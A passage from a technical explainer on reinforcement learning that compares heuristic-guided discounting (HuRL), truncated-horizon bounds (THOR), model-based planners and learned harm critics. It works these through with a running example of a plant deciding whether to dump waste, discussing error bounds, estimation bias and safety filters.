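In 2021, Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The base algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), a deep reinforcement learning method often used for robot control. They ran each final configuration with 30 random seeds.

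In the first task, a robot arm had to reach a target and received −1 on every step until it did. The researchers wrote the heuristic by hand, mainly as −100 times the distance to the target. The original discount factor was 0.9 and λ stayed at about 0.5, so the learner's discount factor was about 0.45, which gives a horizon of just under two steps. HuRL reached the best performance much faster than SAC, which struggled to learn. SAC with potential-based shaping at the original discount factor also struggled.

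For the other four tasks, the heuristic was a neural network trained to predict the returns observed in about 500,000 transitions. The researchers collected these transitions using 50 policies saved during an earlier SAC run. The learners also started by imitating the recorded actions, so the comparison included an SAC learner that started the same way.

| Task | Original γ | Starting λ | Horizon at the start, in steps |
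|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.95 | about 20 instead of 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 50 instead of 100 |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.95 | about 20 instead of 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.90 | about 9 instead of 100 |

HuRL generally learned much faster than the alternatives, though the gain in HalfCheetah was minor and it may have settled on a worse policy in Swimmer. A version that lowered the discount factor with a heuristic of zero did no better than SAC with the head start, so the learned heuristic contributed to the gain. In Hopper, performance fell when the researchers held λ above 0.98, which supports their explanation that the shorter horizon caused the faster learning.

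Adding potential-based shaping to SAC made it perform worse than SAC with the original reward, but the learner in this comparison kept the original discount factor. The comparison did not test shaping with γ for a learner that uses γ', which is the design in the middle column of the plant's table. The case for HuRL over that design depends on the argument about scale.

The experiments also included a simple pessimistic heuristic. A second neural network marked states unlike those in the data, and the heuristic assigned them the lowest recorded return. It did slightly better than the ordinary learned heuristic in HalfCheetah and worse in Humanoid and Swimmer, though it still beat plain SAC. The experiments therefore give little practical support for pessimistic heuristics, but they don't refute the theorem, because this heuristic did not meet the condition for improvability.

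### Sixteen games

The second set of tests used Procgen, a collection of 16 video games that generate new levels for every episode. The agent sees only images. The base algorithm was PPO, with γ = 0.99 and a starting λ of 0.99. Each method ran 20 times per game, for eight million steps per run, with the same settings for every game.

HuRL improved on PPO in half of the games and roughly matched it in most of the others. The heuristics came from 16 policies saved during an earlier PPO run of eight million steps on each game. The learning curves do not count that run, so they measure how well HuRL uses an existing heuristic, not how much total training it needs when it starts without one.

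### When the guidance fades

HuRL normally raises λ to 1 so that errors in the heuristic have no effect by the end of training. This is safe for a harm potential if the reward includes c. The plant's learner then receives the full penalty of 5.90 throughout training, as the source of the penalty shifts from the heuristic to the harm itself.

If the reward leaves out c, only the residue deters dumping, and the residue shrinks as γ' approaches γ. At γ' = 0.5, dumping is worth 5 − 5.59 = −0.59, so the learner treats its waste. When γ' is above about 0.83, the residue is below 2 and the learner dumps, as it did when its window grew from five steps to six.

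Keeping λ fixed would preserve the charge, along with any bias. This can still work well for learning, as in Hopper, where HuRL's best schedule kept λ almost constant at 0.95.

Later work has used both parts of the approach. *Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) combined heuristics with learned value estimates for agents trained on recorded data, and improved performance on 27 datasets. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) uses the mismatched form directly, lowering the learner's discount factor but keeping the original factor in the potential and the shaped reward. According to the paper, a lower factor makes the agent rely more on the potential than on its own value estimates, which it must learn from data. As the factor rises again, the agent recovers the optimal policy.

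Like fading, a constraint on training can limit the damage from a poor guide. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) proposes making policy improvement a constraint when training with heuristic rewards, which designers add to make learning easier. In a study with simulated robots, PPO often failed with rewards designed by non-experts, but the constrained method could reach expert-level performance even with those rewards. A constraint based on the task reward would protect against a bad harm critic only if the task reward included the harm.

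Changing the discount factor is harder when training language models. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) discusses starting with a factor below 1 and raising it gradually, but describes this as impractical. The reward usually comes only at the end of a response and is often all or nothing, so discounting suppresses the signal meant to guide training. Changing the factor also changes the scale of the rewards and can destabilise training.

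At the first token, a learner with a discount factor of 0.99 would give a reward for a correct answer 500 tokens later less than 1% of its full weight. A harm potential would not restore that signal, because it covers only harm. The designer would need a second potential for the expected reward, or a heuristic that estimates the whole return.

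## How estimation error trades off against window length

A harm critic will misjudge some states. An error about the last state in a window of k steps changes the total by γ^k times the error. A longer window therefore makes the learner depend less on the critic, but it also brings back the difficulties of a long horizon. In *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, Sun, Bagnell and Boots proved how the two effects trade off and tested the result on simulated control tasks.

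THOR comes from imitation learning, in which a learner takes guidance from an expert's behaviour. It uses costs instead of rewards, so the learner tries to keep its total low. The potential is an estimate of the expert's cost-to-go, the expected discounted cost from a state onwards. The learner minimises the shaped costs over k steps, which ranks plans in the same way as adding the estimated cost-to-go at the last state to the unshaped costs. If harm were the only cost, the cost-to-go would be the harm value H.

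### Why a perfect estimate makes one step enough

Let V*(s) be the lowest cost-to-go that any policy can achieve from state s. With V* as the potential, the expected shaped cost

c + γV*(s') − V*(s)

is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one, by the Bellman equation. This is the property that Müller and Kudenko described for rewards, and it leaves a one-step learner with nothing to gain from a longer window.

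Counted in rewards again, the plant's best value at s_0 is the 3 it gets for treatment. Treatment then has a shaped reward of 0, and dumping has a shaped reward of −0.90 − 3 = −3.90.

### Two rows of states

An imperfect estimate can mislead a one-step learner at every step. The proof uses an MDP with two rows of states, where each state in the top row has a cost of 0 and each state in the bottom row has a cost of 1. From any state, the learner can move to the next state in either row. The best policy stays in the top row. V* is 0 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, because a learner in the bottom row incurs the cost once and can then move up.

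Suppose the estimate is 0.51 for every top state and 0.49 for every bottom state. Each estimate is wrong by 0.51, and the bottom row has the lower estimate even though it is worse. A one-step learner cannot change the cost of its current state, so it compares only the estimates for the next state and always moves to the bottom row. With γ = 0.99, its total discounted cost is 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 99.

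For an error of size ε, the loss in this example approaches 2γε/(1 − γ) as the two estimates move closer together. Therefore, no guarantee for all one-step learners can be better than order γε/(1 − γ).

### The bound for k steps

For a learner that minimises the k-step total, *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* proves that the loss is at most

2γ^k ε/(1 − γ^k)

provided that the estimate is within ε of V* in every state.

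The proof compares the learner's plan with the best policy over the same k steps. The estimate can overvalue the last state of the learner's plan by at most ε and undervalue the last state reached by the best policy by at most ε. After discounting, the learner's plan therefore loses at most 2γ^k ε relative to the best policy. This loss can recur every k steps, discounted by another γ^k each time, so the total is at most 2γ^k ε (1 + γ^k + γ^{2k} + …), which gives the bound.

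This sum has one loss for every k steps, so it fits a learner that finishes each plan before making another. The theorem instead assumes one fixed policy that minimises the k-step total from every state, but such a policy does not always exist. In the two-row example, the best two-step plan from any state is to move to the top row and then to the bottom row, and no fixed policy can follow that plan from each state it reaches.

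Most planners replan after every step. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) point out in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that such a planner chooses like a one-step learner with a better estimate, obtained by looking k − 1 steps beyond each possible next state. Every step of exact look-ahead multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the improved estimate is within γ^{k−1} ε of V*. Singh and Yee proved in 1994 that a one-step learner loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ). Replacing ε with γ^{k−1} ε in their bound shows that a planner that replans loses at most 2γ^k ε/(1 − γ).

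The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, leaving out the constant 2.

| Window, k | Finishes each plan: γ^k/(1 − γ^k) | Replans every step: γ^k/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 37 |

The guarantee for replanning is weaker because the planner might incur the loss from the first step of one plan, drop that plan, and then incur the loss from the first step of another. Replanning can also help. In the two-row example, a two-step planner's plan always includes a move to the bottom row on the second step, but the planner replans after the first step and never goes there. A learner that finishes ten-step plans visits the bottom row once every ten steps and incurs a loss of about 9.5.

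The paper concludes that looking more than one step ahead guarantees a better policy than the one-step choice. This is a comparison of worst cases, since the lower bound comes from one specially built MDP. When the harm value is exact, the one-step plant treats its waste just as the three-step plant does.

### The margin between dumping and treating

These bounds are hard to apply to a harm critic because ε is the critic's distance from V*, which covers the whole return, not just harm. If dumping also frees land worth 10 when the harm occurs, a critic that predicts the harm exactly still has an ε of at least 10.

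The bounds also count errors that don't affect the learner's choice. For example, overestimating harm by the same amount everywhere raises ε but can change the choice only if a plan ends the episode early.

An error affects behaviour only if it is large enough to reverse the order of two actions. Suppose the critic reports a fraction α of the true harm. Dumping is then worth 5 − 5.90α to the plant, and it beats treatment only if

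α < 2/5.90 = 0.34

The critic can therefore underestimate the harm by almost two-thirds without changing the plant's decision. If it underestimates the harm by slightly more, the plant dumps and loses the whole margin of 3.90.

The critical fraction is 34% for every window of up to five steps, but the absolute error the plant can tolerate grows with the window. The one-step plant treats its waste unless the critic underestimates the harm value of s_1 by more than 4.34. The limit is 5.36 at s_3 for the three-step plant and 6.61 at s_5 for the five-step plant. With six steps or more, the reward itself includes the harm.

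These figures assume that the critic is right about the treated plant. If it can also predict harm there that doesn't exist, the two errors add up, and each can be only half as large. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) states the general condition that errors of at most Λ in each action's score can change the choice only where the best two actions' scores differ by at most 2Λ. With errors of up to 2 in every state, the three-step plant's scores move by at most 0.729 × 2 = 1.46. Twice that is 2.92, less than the gap of 3.90, so the plant loses nothing. The k-step bound would allow a loss of 10.8.

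A low average error doesn't guarantee a good decision either. If a critic is exact in 999 of 1,000 states but wrongly estimates no harm in the other, s_3, its average error is only about 0.008, yet the three-step plant dumps its waste. A designer should test the critic on the states where competing plans end and compare its errors there with the margin between those plans.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) notes that mistakes are more likely where the margin is small, but matter less there. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) concludes that noise does the most damage when the margin is about as large as the noise. It also warns that bias can spread between states' estimates during training, which can make even a much worse action look best.

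When an action harms others, choosing it wrongly can be a serious mistake even if the alternative is only slightly better. If dumping earned 8.80, its total value would be 2.90, compared with 3 for treatment. A critic that underestimated the harm by 2% would then lead the plant to dump. The plant's total would fall by only 0.10, but people downstream would suffer the full harm of 10. The mistake is as small as the 0.10 suggests only if 10 is the right figure for their loss.

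A designer might try to widen the margin. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) does this by changing the update rule for action values while preserving an optimal policy, and in its experiments, learners with approximate values performed much better. Potential-based shaping can't widen the margin for a full-horizon learner, because it shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

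### THOR on control tasks

THOR learns a policy from experience, without a model of the environment, by making actions with low subsequent costs more likely. An ordinary method of this type counts every later cost against an action, but THOR counts only the shaped costs of the next k steps. This reduces the random variation in the updates, since less can happen in k steps than in a whole episode.

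To get the estimate for their 2018 experiments, the researchers first trained an expert with TRPO-GAE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They recorded its behaviour and used temporal-difference learning to train a value function on the recordings. This method moves each state's estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They did not use the expert after that. The recordings may have covered only a small part of the possible states, so the estimate was rough.

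They compared THOR with TRPO-GAE, which had no such estimate, and with AggreVaTeD, an imitation method equivalent to THOR with k = 1. They ran each method with 25 random seeds and tuned only k.

Three of the tasks had a small set of actions and gave no reward until the agent succeeded:

- In Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part arm, windows longer than one step worked much better than one step. When the researchers cut the episodes to 200 steps, so that random behaviour rarely earned a reward, THOR learned faster than TRPO-GAE at every k they tried. At k = 50 and k = 100 it also did significantly better.
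- In Mountain Car, a one-step window did well on average. With k = 10, the average plus one standard deviation was much higher, which suggests that some runs improved on the expert's estimate.
- In a version of Cart Pole, THOR could beat TRPO-GAE with windows much shorter than the episode, and longer windows generally gave better results.

The other four tasks were simulated robots with continuous movements: an inverted pendulum, a double pendulum, Hopper and Swimmer. The one-step learner learned very little on these. THOR needed a k of about 20% to 30% of the original horizon to do well. Even with k equal to the full horizon, the shaped reward gave better results than TRPO-GAE. The paper reports these scores as learning curves, not exact figures.

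The robot results are discouraging for a harm charge with a very short window. The estimate covered the whole return and came from a competent expert, but it was not accurate enough for one-step choices. However, the tests did not measure whether the errors were larger than the margins between actions, and those margins may be wider for a harm critic.

### A planner with an imperfect model

A planner also needs a model to predict where its actions will lead. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, extended the k-step bound to a planner that learns both its model and its end value. Let m be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured as the most that the model can misjudge the probability of any set of outcomes. If the planner finds the best plan under its model, its loss is at most

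2/(1 − γ^k) × [C + γ^k ε]

where

C = m × [R_max Σ tγ^t + kγ^k V_max], for t = 0 to k − 1

R_max is the largest reward and V_max the largest end value. The factors t and k appear because the model's errors accumulate, so after t steps its predicted probabilities can be wrong by up to tm.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead helps when errors in the end value outweigh errors in the model. *Look Before Leap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a planner that accounts for its model's uncertainty. The bound can be used to calculate how accurate the model must be. If V_max is as large as the rewards allow, R_max/(1 − γ), model error adds 2γmR_max/(1 − γ)² to the bound for any window length. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, this is 19,800m. A one-step learner that knows the true effects of its actions loses at most 198ε, and the ten-step planner loses at most 19,800m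 + 18.9ε. The ten-step guarantee is therefore better only if m is below about 0.009ε, which means that for an end-value error of 1, the model must misplace less than 1% of the probability.

The proof again assumes that the planner carries out all k actions before it replans. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the bound for a newer family of planners and gives a larger one for training that alternates between improving the policy and re-estimating its value. That larger bound multiplies the estimation error by 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 19,800 when γ = 0.99.

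Planning can also make the estimate worse if the learner uses it carelessly to train the critic. Efroni and colleagues studied a critic trained on the returns of a k-step planner, where each return combines m observed steps with the critic's old estimate of what follows. They constructed an example in which a single update multiplies the largest error by γ^m + γ^k, which is about 1.89 with γ = 0.99, one observed step and a ten-step planner. They fix this by replacing the old estimates with the values the planner has already computed for the states one step ahead. With a suitable starting estimate and no noise, each update then multiplies the largest error by at most γ^k, or about 0.90.

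In 2020, Sikchi and colleagues tested their planner, LOOP, on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with an end value from the robot-control algorithm SAC. LOOP needed much less experience than SAC alone. A planner with the same window but no end value performed poorly, as did one whose end value described the average behaviour in its stored data instead of good behaviour. On fixed sets of recorded data, adding LOOP to two existing learning methods raised their scores by an average of 15.9% for one and 29.5% for the other.

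They also built safeLOOP, a version for tasks where actions can cause harm. It maximises reward inside the window plus an end value that estimates later reward, and it rejects any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a limit. In navigation tasks with obstacles, safeLOOP reached higher rewards than three established safe-learning methods and learned a low-harm policy sooner. In a driving task, it learned to drift around a circle with the fewest violations during training, while planners without an end value failed to learn drifting.

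safeLOOP counts harm only inside its window. The three-step plant could dump its waste under any limit, even zero, because no harm occurs in the first three steps. Adding γ^k H(s_k) to the predicted harm would correct this, because the constraint would then count 5.90 for dumping. The published tests did not include such a term.

### Trucks and drones

*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues, 2026) tests a highway planner that looks three steps ahead and takes its end cost from a deep Q-network trained beforehand. Other vehicles in the simulation responded to the truck, so its actions could change the traffic that the network had learned to predict. The planner had no collisions and a lower cost than the learned policy alone, and a lower cost than versions of the planner that used no end cost or estimated it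 by simulating a simple driving policy.

Their traffic model also shows why a longer window isn't always better. It predicts positions from noisy measurements of each vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The position uncertainty due to the acceleration measurement is 15 times as large at ten steps as at three.

Hamze and colleagues justify the short window with a result by Bertsekas. He showed that planning with an approximate end value and carrying out only the first action is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that converges quickly from a good starting point. The resulting policy can therefore be closer to optimal than the estimate it uses. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a simple system with one state variable, linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the planner keeps the system stable whenever its estimate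 of future cost is above a certain threshold. Any overestimate keeps the system stable, but an estimate that is too low can let the state grow without limit. Looking further ahead generally widens the range of estimates that keep the system stable.

A planner can also apply the learned value before the end of the window. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) uses it as a cost at every waypoint, including the last. With an unadjusted harm value, this would penalize the plant several times for the same waste.

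The closest test to a one-step harm charge comes from Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*. A safety filter overrides a controller's command when the command would break a safety rule. The usual filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule now, which can lead to larger corrections later. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a neural network W to estimate the total cost of later corrections, and penalised a command when

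cost of correction + W(s') − W(s)

was above zero. This is the shaped cost with W as the potential and no discounting. The safety rule stayed in force whatever W predicted.

The filter was tested on a simulated drone that had to fly past two obstacles, in 90-step runs from 100 new starting points. The size of a correction was measured as the squared difference between the original command and the one the filter applied.

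| Method | Mean total cost | Mean time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Usual filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| 15-step planner | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned estimate gave most of the benefit of looking 15 steps ahead, in about 13% of the computing time. Two more networks, trained from different random starting values, gave nearly the same savings. In one run, the usual filter let the first command through at no cost, although W predicted that this would add 2.04 to later costs. The new filter made an early correction that cost 0.72, and the run's total cost fell from 218.0 to 93.6.

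The estimate's error averaged 1.62 and reached 20.55, measured against the best plans an offline solver could find from the test starting points. A learner that minimises only the immediate cost plus W provably loses at most 2Nε over N steps. Taking the largest error as ε, the limit over 90 steps is 3,699, about 18 times the usual filter's mean cost. The tested filter has a different bound, which counts the estimation error only at the start and end of a run but adds all the penalised excesses along the way, and these can't be bounded in advance.

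After a run, a designer can calculate a bound that does not require ε. The estimates for intermediate states cancel, so the total cost is at most W at the start, minus W at the end, plus the recorded excesses. For the run described above, this gives 100.67, close to the actual 93.6. The same sum would also bound harm, but only harm that occurs during the run. After three steps of seeping waste, for example, it would correctly show that the plant had caused no harm so far.

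## Harm critics learned from data

The plant's harm values so far, such as 6.56 just after dumping, have come from arithmetic. In practice, a designer would have to train a harm critic on records of what happened after plants dumped waste. The critic can overestimate or underestimate harm, but several common causes lead it to underestimate. The plant figures below are also calculated from the definitions, not measured in experiments.

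### Fitting the estimate

Most critics use temporal-difference learning, as THOR's did. When a record shows a move from s to s' with harm cost c, training moves the estimate H(s) towards

target = c + γH(s')

Designers usually train a harm critic to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the Bellman target, which is the harm observed at the current step plus the discounted estimate of harm from the next state. Minimising squared error makes the critic estimate the mean outcome, so a leak that happens once in a hundred times still raises the estimate. If the critic minimised absolute error instead, it would estimate the median, which is zero for any harm that occurs less than half the time.

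As in the Q-learning example, estimates of harm spread back only one state per leak. Suppose the critic starts with every estimate at zero and moves a state's estimate a tenth of the way to its target each time the waste passes through that state. The estimate for s_1 stays at zero until the fifth leak. A one-step learner stops dumping when this estimate reaches about a third of its true value, which takes 39 leaks.

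The critic could instead be trained on complete records, using the discounted harm that actually followed each state as the target. At the same learning rate, four leaks would then be enough. But this method needs an unbroken record from the dumping to the leak, whereas Bellman targets can combine a record of s_0 to s_3 with another of s_3 to s_6. A program can also reuse stored records, so the 39 updates don't necessarily require a new leak each time.

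### Harm beyond the end of the record

If every record stops at s_3, neither method works. A critic that treats the stop as a true end learns that dumping causes no harm. A critic that bootstraps uses its estimate for s_3, which is still the network's arbitrary initial output because no record shows what follows. Training then sets the estimate for s_2 to 0.9 times that number and the estimate for s_1 to 0.81 times it. These estimates match their targets perfectly, so a low training error is no evidence that the critic is right.

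However, the plant can learn in three-step episodes while its critic trains on records that follow the waste for six steps or more. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) formally states a similar requirement for how long the horizon must be. Its method is a shield, which overrides a learner's action when the risk of breaking a safety rule is too high. Its proofs assume a finite horizon within which any unacceptable risk becomes apparent. For example, a car that has passed its minimum stopping distance will hit the obstacle within a bounded time. The paper suggests lengthening the horizon until the system reaches the desired level of safety. For the plant, this would work only if the tests lasted long enough to include the leak. If every test stopped after three steps, the designer would see a perfect safety record and no reason to lengthen the horizon.

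A simulator can also supply the later steps. In the Atari game Seaquest, one of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Their program learned a model of the game and, before each move, simulated 512 continuations of up to 50 steps in which a cautious backup policy took over. Over five runs, the violation rate was 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 17.9 × 10⁻⁴ for the same type of learner without a safety rule, and the scores were similar. But a learned simulator covers only the transitions in its training data, so it could predict the movement of the plant's waste from s_3 to the leak only if some record covered those steps. A simulator built from the physics of seepage would avoid this gap, but any errors in the physics would affect its predictions.

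The third option is to label old records with their outcomes. If an inspector later traces a leak to waste last recorded in s_3, the designer can give that state a target of 8.10, and Bellman targets will propagate the harm back to s_1. These labels arrive late, so the designer has to treat recent records as unfinished rather than harmless. If two-thirds of the records had no known outcome yet and the designer entered zero for them, the critic would learn only a third of the true harm, and the plant would dump its waste.

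### Too few examples of harm

Suppose the waste leaks only one time in a hundred, but causes harm of 1,000 when it does. The expected harm is still 10. There is a 37% chance that 100 complete records include no leaks, and a critic trained on them would then estimate zero harm. With 500 records, there is still a 4% chance of at most one leak, which would make the critic's estimate low enough for the plant to dump the waste.

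Theory asks for far more data than this. One version of RECREG estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Its guarantee requires the learner to try each action in each state a number of times of the order of

(h/ε)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

Here h is the horizon within which harm appears, ε is the tolerated error in the estimated risk, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimate fails. With h = 6 and ε = 0.01, the first factor alone is 360,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner may need far fewer trials. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of trials in the formula, and those trials include the harmful actions.

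A learner that succeeds in avoiding harm also stops producing the examples of harm its critic needs. Once the plant treats all its waste, new records contain no dumping. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) empties its store of records at the start of each training epoch, so its critic learns only from recent behaviour. A critic trained this way could forget a danger that the learner now avoids. Keeping old records of harm would help, although they describe what happened under an earlier policy.

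### The policy the critic assumes

The choice of target determines which future policy the harm value assumes. Zhang and Guo average over the next actions that the current policy might take:

target = c + γ × expected value of Q(s', a'), for a' chosen by the current policy

Here the critic Q(s, a) predicts the expected harm if the learner takes action a in state s and then keeps following its current policy. RECREG's critic instead predicts what will happen if the backup policy, which is trained only to avoid violations, takes over after the next action. Goodall and Belardinelli argue that this is less restrictive than assuming the usual mixture of task policy and backup, which can lead a critic to block actions from which the backup could still recover.

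A critic that assumes the safest policy suits a shield, whose backup policy actually takes over. A shaping term only changes the reward, so it doesn't ensure that the learner will follow the safest policy. Suppose the plant can dig up its waste one step after dumping, for a reward of −8. The safest policy always digs, so the critic gives s_1 a harm value of zero. The shaping term then doesn't penalize dumping, and a one-step learner dumps for the reward of 5. In s_1 it leaves the waste, because leaving it gives −6.56 and digging gives −8. The critic's value is correct for the safest policy, but the learner doesn't follow that policy, so people downstream suffer the full harm.

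A critic that estimates future harm under the current policy avoids this error, but its estimates go out of date as the learner changes its behaviour. It then needs new records to update them.

### A minimum over noisy estimates

A critic for the safest policy takes the lowest estimated harm among the next actions:

target = c + γ × min Q(s', a')

RECREG trains its backup policy with a target of this form. With finite data, the minimum tends to select an estimate that is too low. If two actions both cause harm of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low, the lower of the two averages 9. With four such actions, the lowest averages 8.25. This mirrors the error in sampling planners, which overrate actions because they pick the highest estimate.

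The bias grows as it passes back to earlier states. Suppose the plant has two equally harmful ways to store the waste in each state from s_1 to s_5, with independent errors of this size. The average error is −1 in s_5 but −4.10 in s_1, where the true harm value is 6.56. With four ways to store the waste, the average error in s_1 is −7.17, so the estimated harm is below zero and the one-step plant dumps the waste. This is consistent with RECREG's convergence proof, which assumes that the learner visits every state and action infinitely often, which removes the noise.

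Zhang and Guo's target reduces this bias by averaging over the policy's actions, although some of it returns if the policy favours actions with low harm estimates. A designer can also introduce the bias by accident. Many deep reinforcement learning programs, including common versions of SAC, train two value networks and use the lower estimate so that the learner does not become too optimistic about reward. In a harm critic, using the lower estimate makes the learner more optimistic, so the cautious choice is the higher one.

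### A learner that finds the gaps

A learner chooses where to go, so it can seek out the critic's errors. Suppose the plant has 20 possible dumping sites, all equally harmful, and for each site the critic has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting no harm. The average estimate is 95% of the true harm. But there is a 64% chance that at least one site looks harmless, and the plant will dump there.

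Potential-based shaping can even reward such a move. If the plant has inherited waste in s_1 and moves it to a site where the critic wrongly predicts no harm, the shaping term adds 6.56 to the reward. A three-step learner keeps this gain if the leak happens after its three-step window ends.

Overestimates of harm persist because the learner avoids the affected states, so it never collects the records that would correct the critic. The learner does visit states whose harm is underestimated, and those visits correct the critic unless the records end before the harm occurs.

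### Overestimating on purpose

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a critic to predict the probability that an action will lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over. The critic is designed to lean towards overestimating this probability. Its only feedback from the environment is whether a failure has occurred, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything.

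Training minimises

½ × (squared Bellman error) + α × [Q(s, recorded action) − Q(s, policy's action)]

Both terms are averages over the stored records. The second term lowers the estimated risk of the recorded actions and raises the estimated risk of the actions that the current policy would choose. These effects cancel where the policy matches the recorded behavior, so the estimates rise mainly where the policy departs from it, which is where a learner is likely to find gaps in the data. To use such a critic as a potential, a designer could average the estimates over the policy's actions in each state.

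Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a harm critic differently, to filter actions. The agent samples an action from its policy and takes it only if the critic's risk estimate is below a limit. Otherwise it samples again, up to 100 times, and if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The limit is (1 − γ) times the gap between the tolerated failure rate and the rate in the previous epoch. With γ = 0.99, a tolerated rate of 3% and no failures in the previous epoch, the limit is 0.0003. The critic also constrains updates to the policy.

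In 2020, the researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two required navigating around traps, two required pushing a block with a robot arm, and one required a four-legged robot to walk without falling. Each method ran with four random seeds. The conservative critic cut the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, while earning comparable or better task rewards. It also failed less often than a learner whose reward dropped by 10 at each failure, which resembles the plant's reward of r − c. This comparison does not isolate the value of foresight, because only the conservative method filtered its actions in this way.

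When the researchers lowered the tolerated failure rate, the agents failed less often, but their task rewards rose more slowly. Even with a tolerated rate of zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate, and failures took about 500 episodes to fall below the specified rates. The researchers also warn that a critic that overestimates harm too much would leave no acceptable action, so the agent stops sampling after 100 attempts.

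The paper's theory offers less protection than the experiments suggest. It proves an upper limit on the failure probability of each new policy, and overestimating the risk lowers that limit. On the paper's worst-case assumptions, bringing the limit down to the tolerated rate requires an average overestimate of more than

2√(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)

where δ restricts how much one update can change the policy. With the settings in the experiments, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 28. But the critic's estimates are probabilities, which the researchers cap at 1, so no overestimate could be that large. The evidence for the method is therefore the measured fall in failures.

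Overestimating harm by a constant amount also affects a filter and a potential differently. The filter compares each estimate with a fixed limit, so adding 0.1 to every estimate can block every action. In a potential, the same shift largely cancels, except when an episode ends.

### Multiplying the reward

Zhang and Guo use a harm critic to scale the reward. They object that earlier methods penalise a learner only for the harm it has already caused and ignore the harm to come. (They call those penalties reward shaping, but the penalties are not potential-based.) Their method adds the harm so far to the critic's estimate of later harm, and multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the total:

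weight = [b^d/(b^d − 1)] × [1 − b^(total − d)]

Here d is the amount of harm the designer will tolerate in an episode, and b sets how sharply the weight falls. With the paper's main settings, d = 25 and b = 3, the weight is 1 when the total is 0 and still 0.996 at a total of 20. It drops to 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25, and −2 at 26.

The method therefore enforces a limit but barely penalizes harm below it, while a harm potential penalizes every unit. Suppose the plant's limit is 5 and b = 3, and the plant earns an ordinary income of 1 on every step after its decision. The critic's estimate for dumping is 5.90, which the method clips to 5. The table compares the rewards after dumping.

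| Transition | r | r − c + H(s) − γH(s') | Weight × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 to s_1 (dumping) | 5 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Each step from s_1 to s_5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s_5 to s_6 (the leak) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each step after the leak | 1 | 1 | −243 |

Both designs make a short-sighted plant treat its waste. The weighted reward never refunds the charge, so it does not need a separate −c term. But it keeps penalising the plant after the leak, when no action can undo the harm. It also depends on the harm so far, so the state would have to include that harm.

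The two designs differ more when the plant can repair damage. Suppose the plant inherits waste in s_1, digging costs 2 and there is no other income. Under the harm potential, digging earns 6.56 − 2 = 4.56 and waiting earns nothing, so even a one-step plant digs. Under the weighted reward, digging lowers the expected harm to zero and restores the weight to 1, but the weight then multiplies a reward of −2. Waiting earns 0, so the plant waits. The problem is worse once the plant is over its limit, because the weight is then negative and turns an expense into income. Zhang and Guo describe the weight as a way to penalise positive rewards.

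They also bias the critic toward low estimates, the opposite of what Bharadhwaj and colleagues do. To prevent overestimates, they add λQ² to its training error, with λ = 0.1. For a critic with a separate entry for each state and action, this divides every target by 1.1. Since each target contains the next estimate, the division repeats at every step of the delay. The estimate for s_1 falls to 62% of its true value, and an estimate of harm 20 steps away would fall to 15%, on top of the ordinary discounting. The penalty may matter little when the agent can reach a hazard within a few steps, but it is a poor choice for long-delayed harm.

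The researchers tested the method on six simulated navigation and pushing tasks, with three runs for each. It kept the average harm close to the limit of 25 per episode and earned more reward than two other methods that roughly respected the limit. Learners that earned more reward in some tasks went well over the limit. Removing the penalty on high estimates made learning less stable in the two tasks where the researchers tried it, although the final rewards were similar in one.

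The experiments also support using a looser limit early in training. Zhang and Guo start with twice the final limit and lower it over the first 50 epochs, because an untrained critic can penalise harmless behaviour. With a fixed limit, the agent earned much less reward early in training in one task, and in a harder task it sometimes failed to learn a good policy. None of the comparison methods used a harm estimate as a potential, so the results do not show whether that design works better than Zhang and Guo's.

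### A shaping test with a different potential

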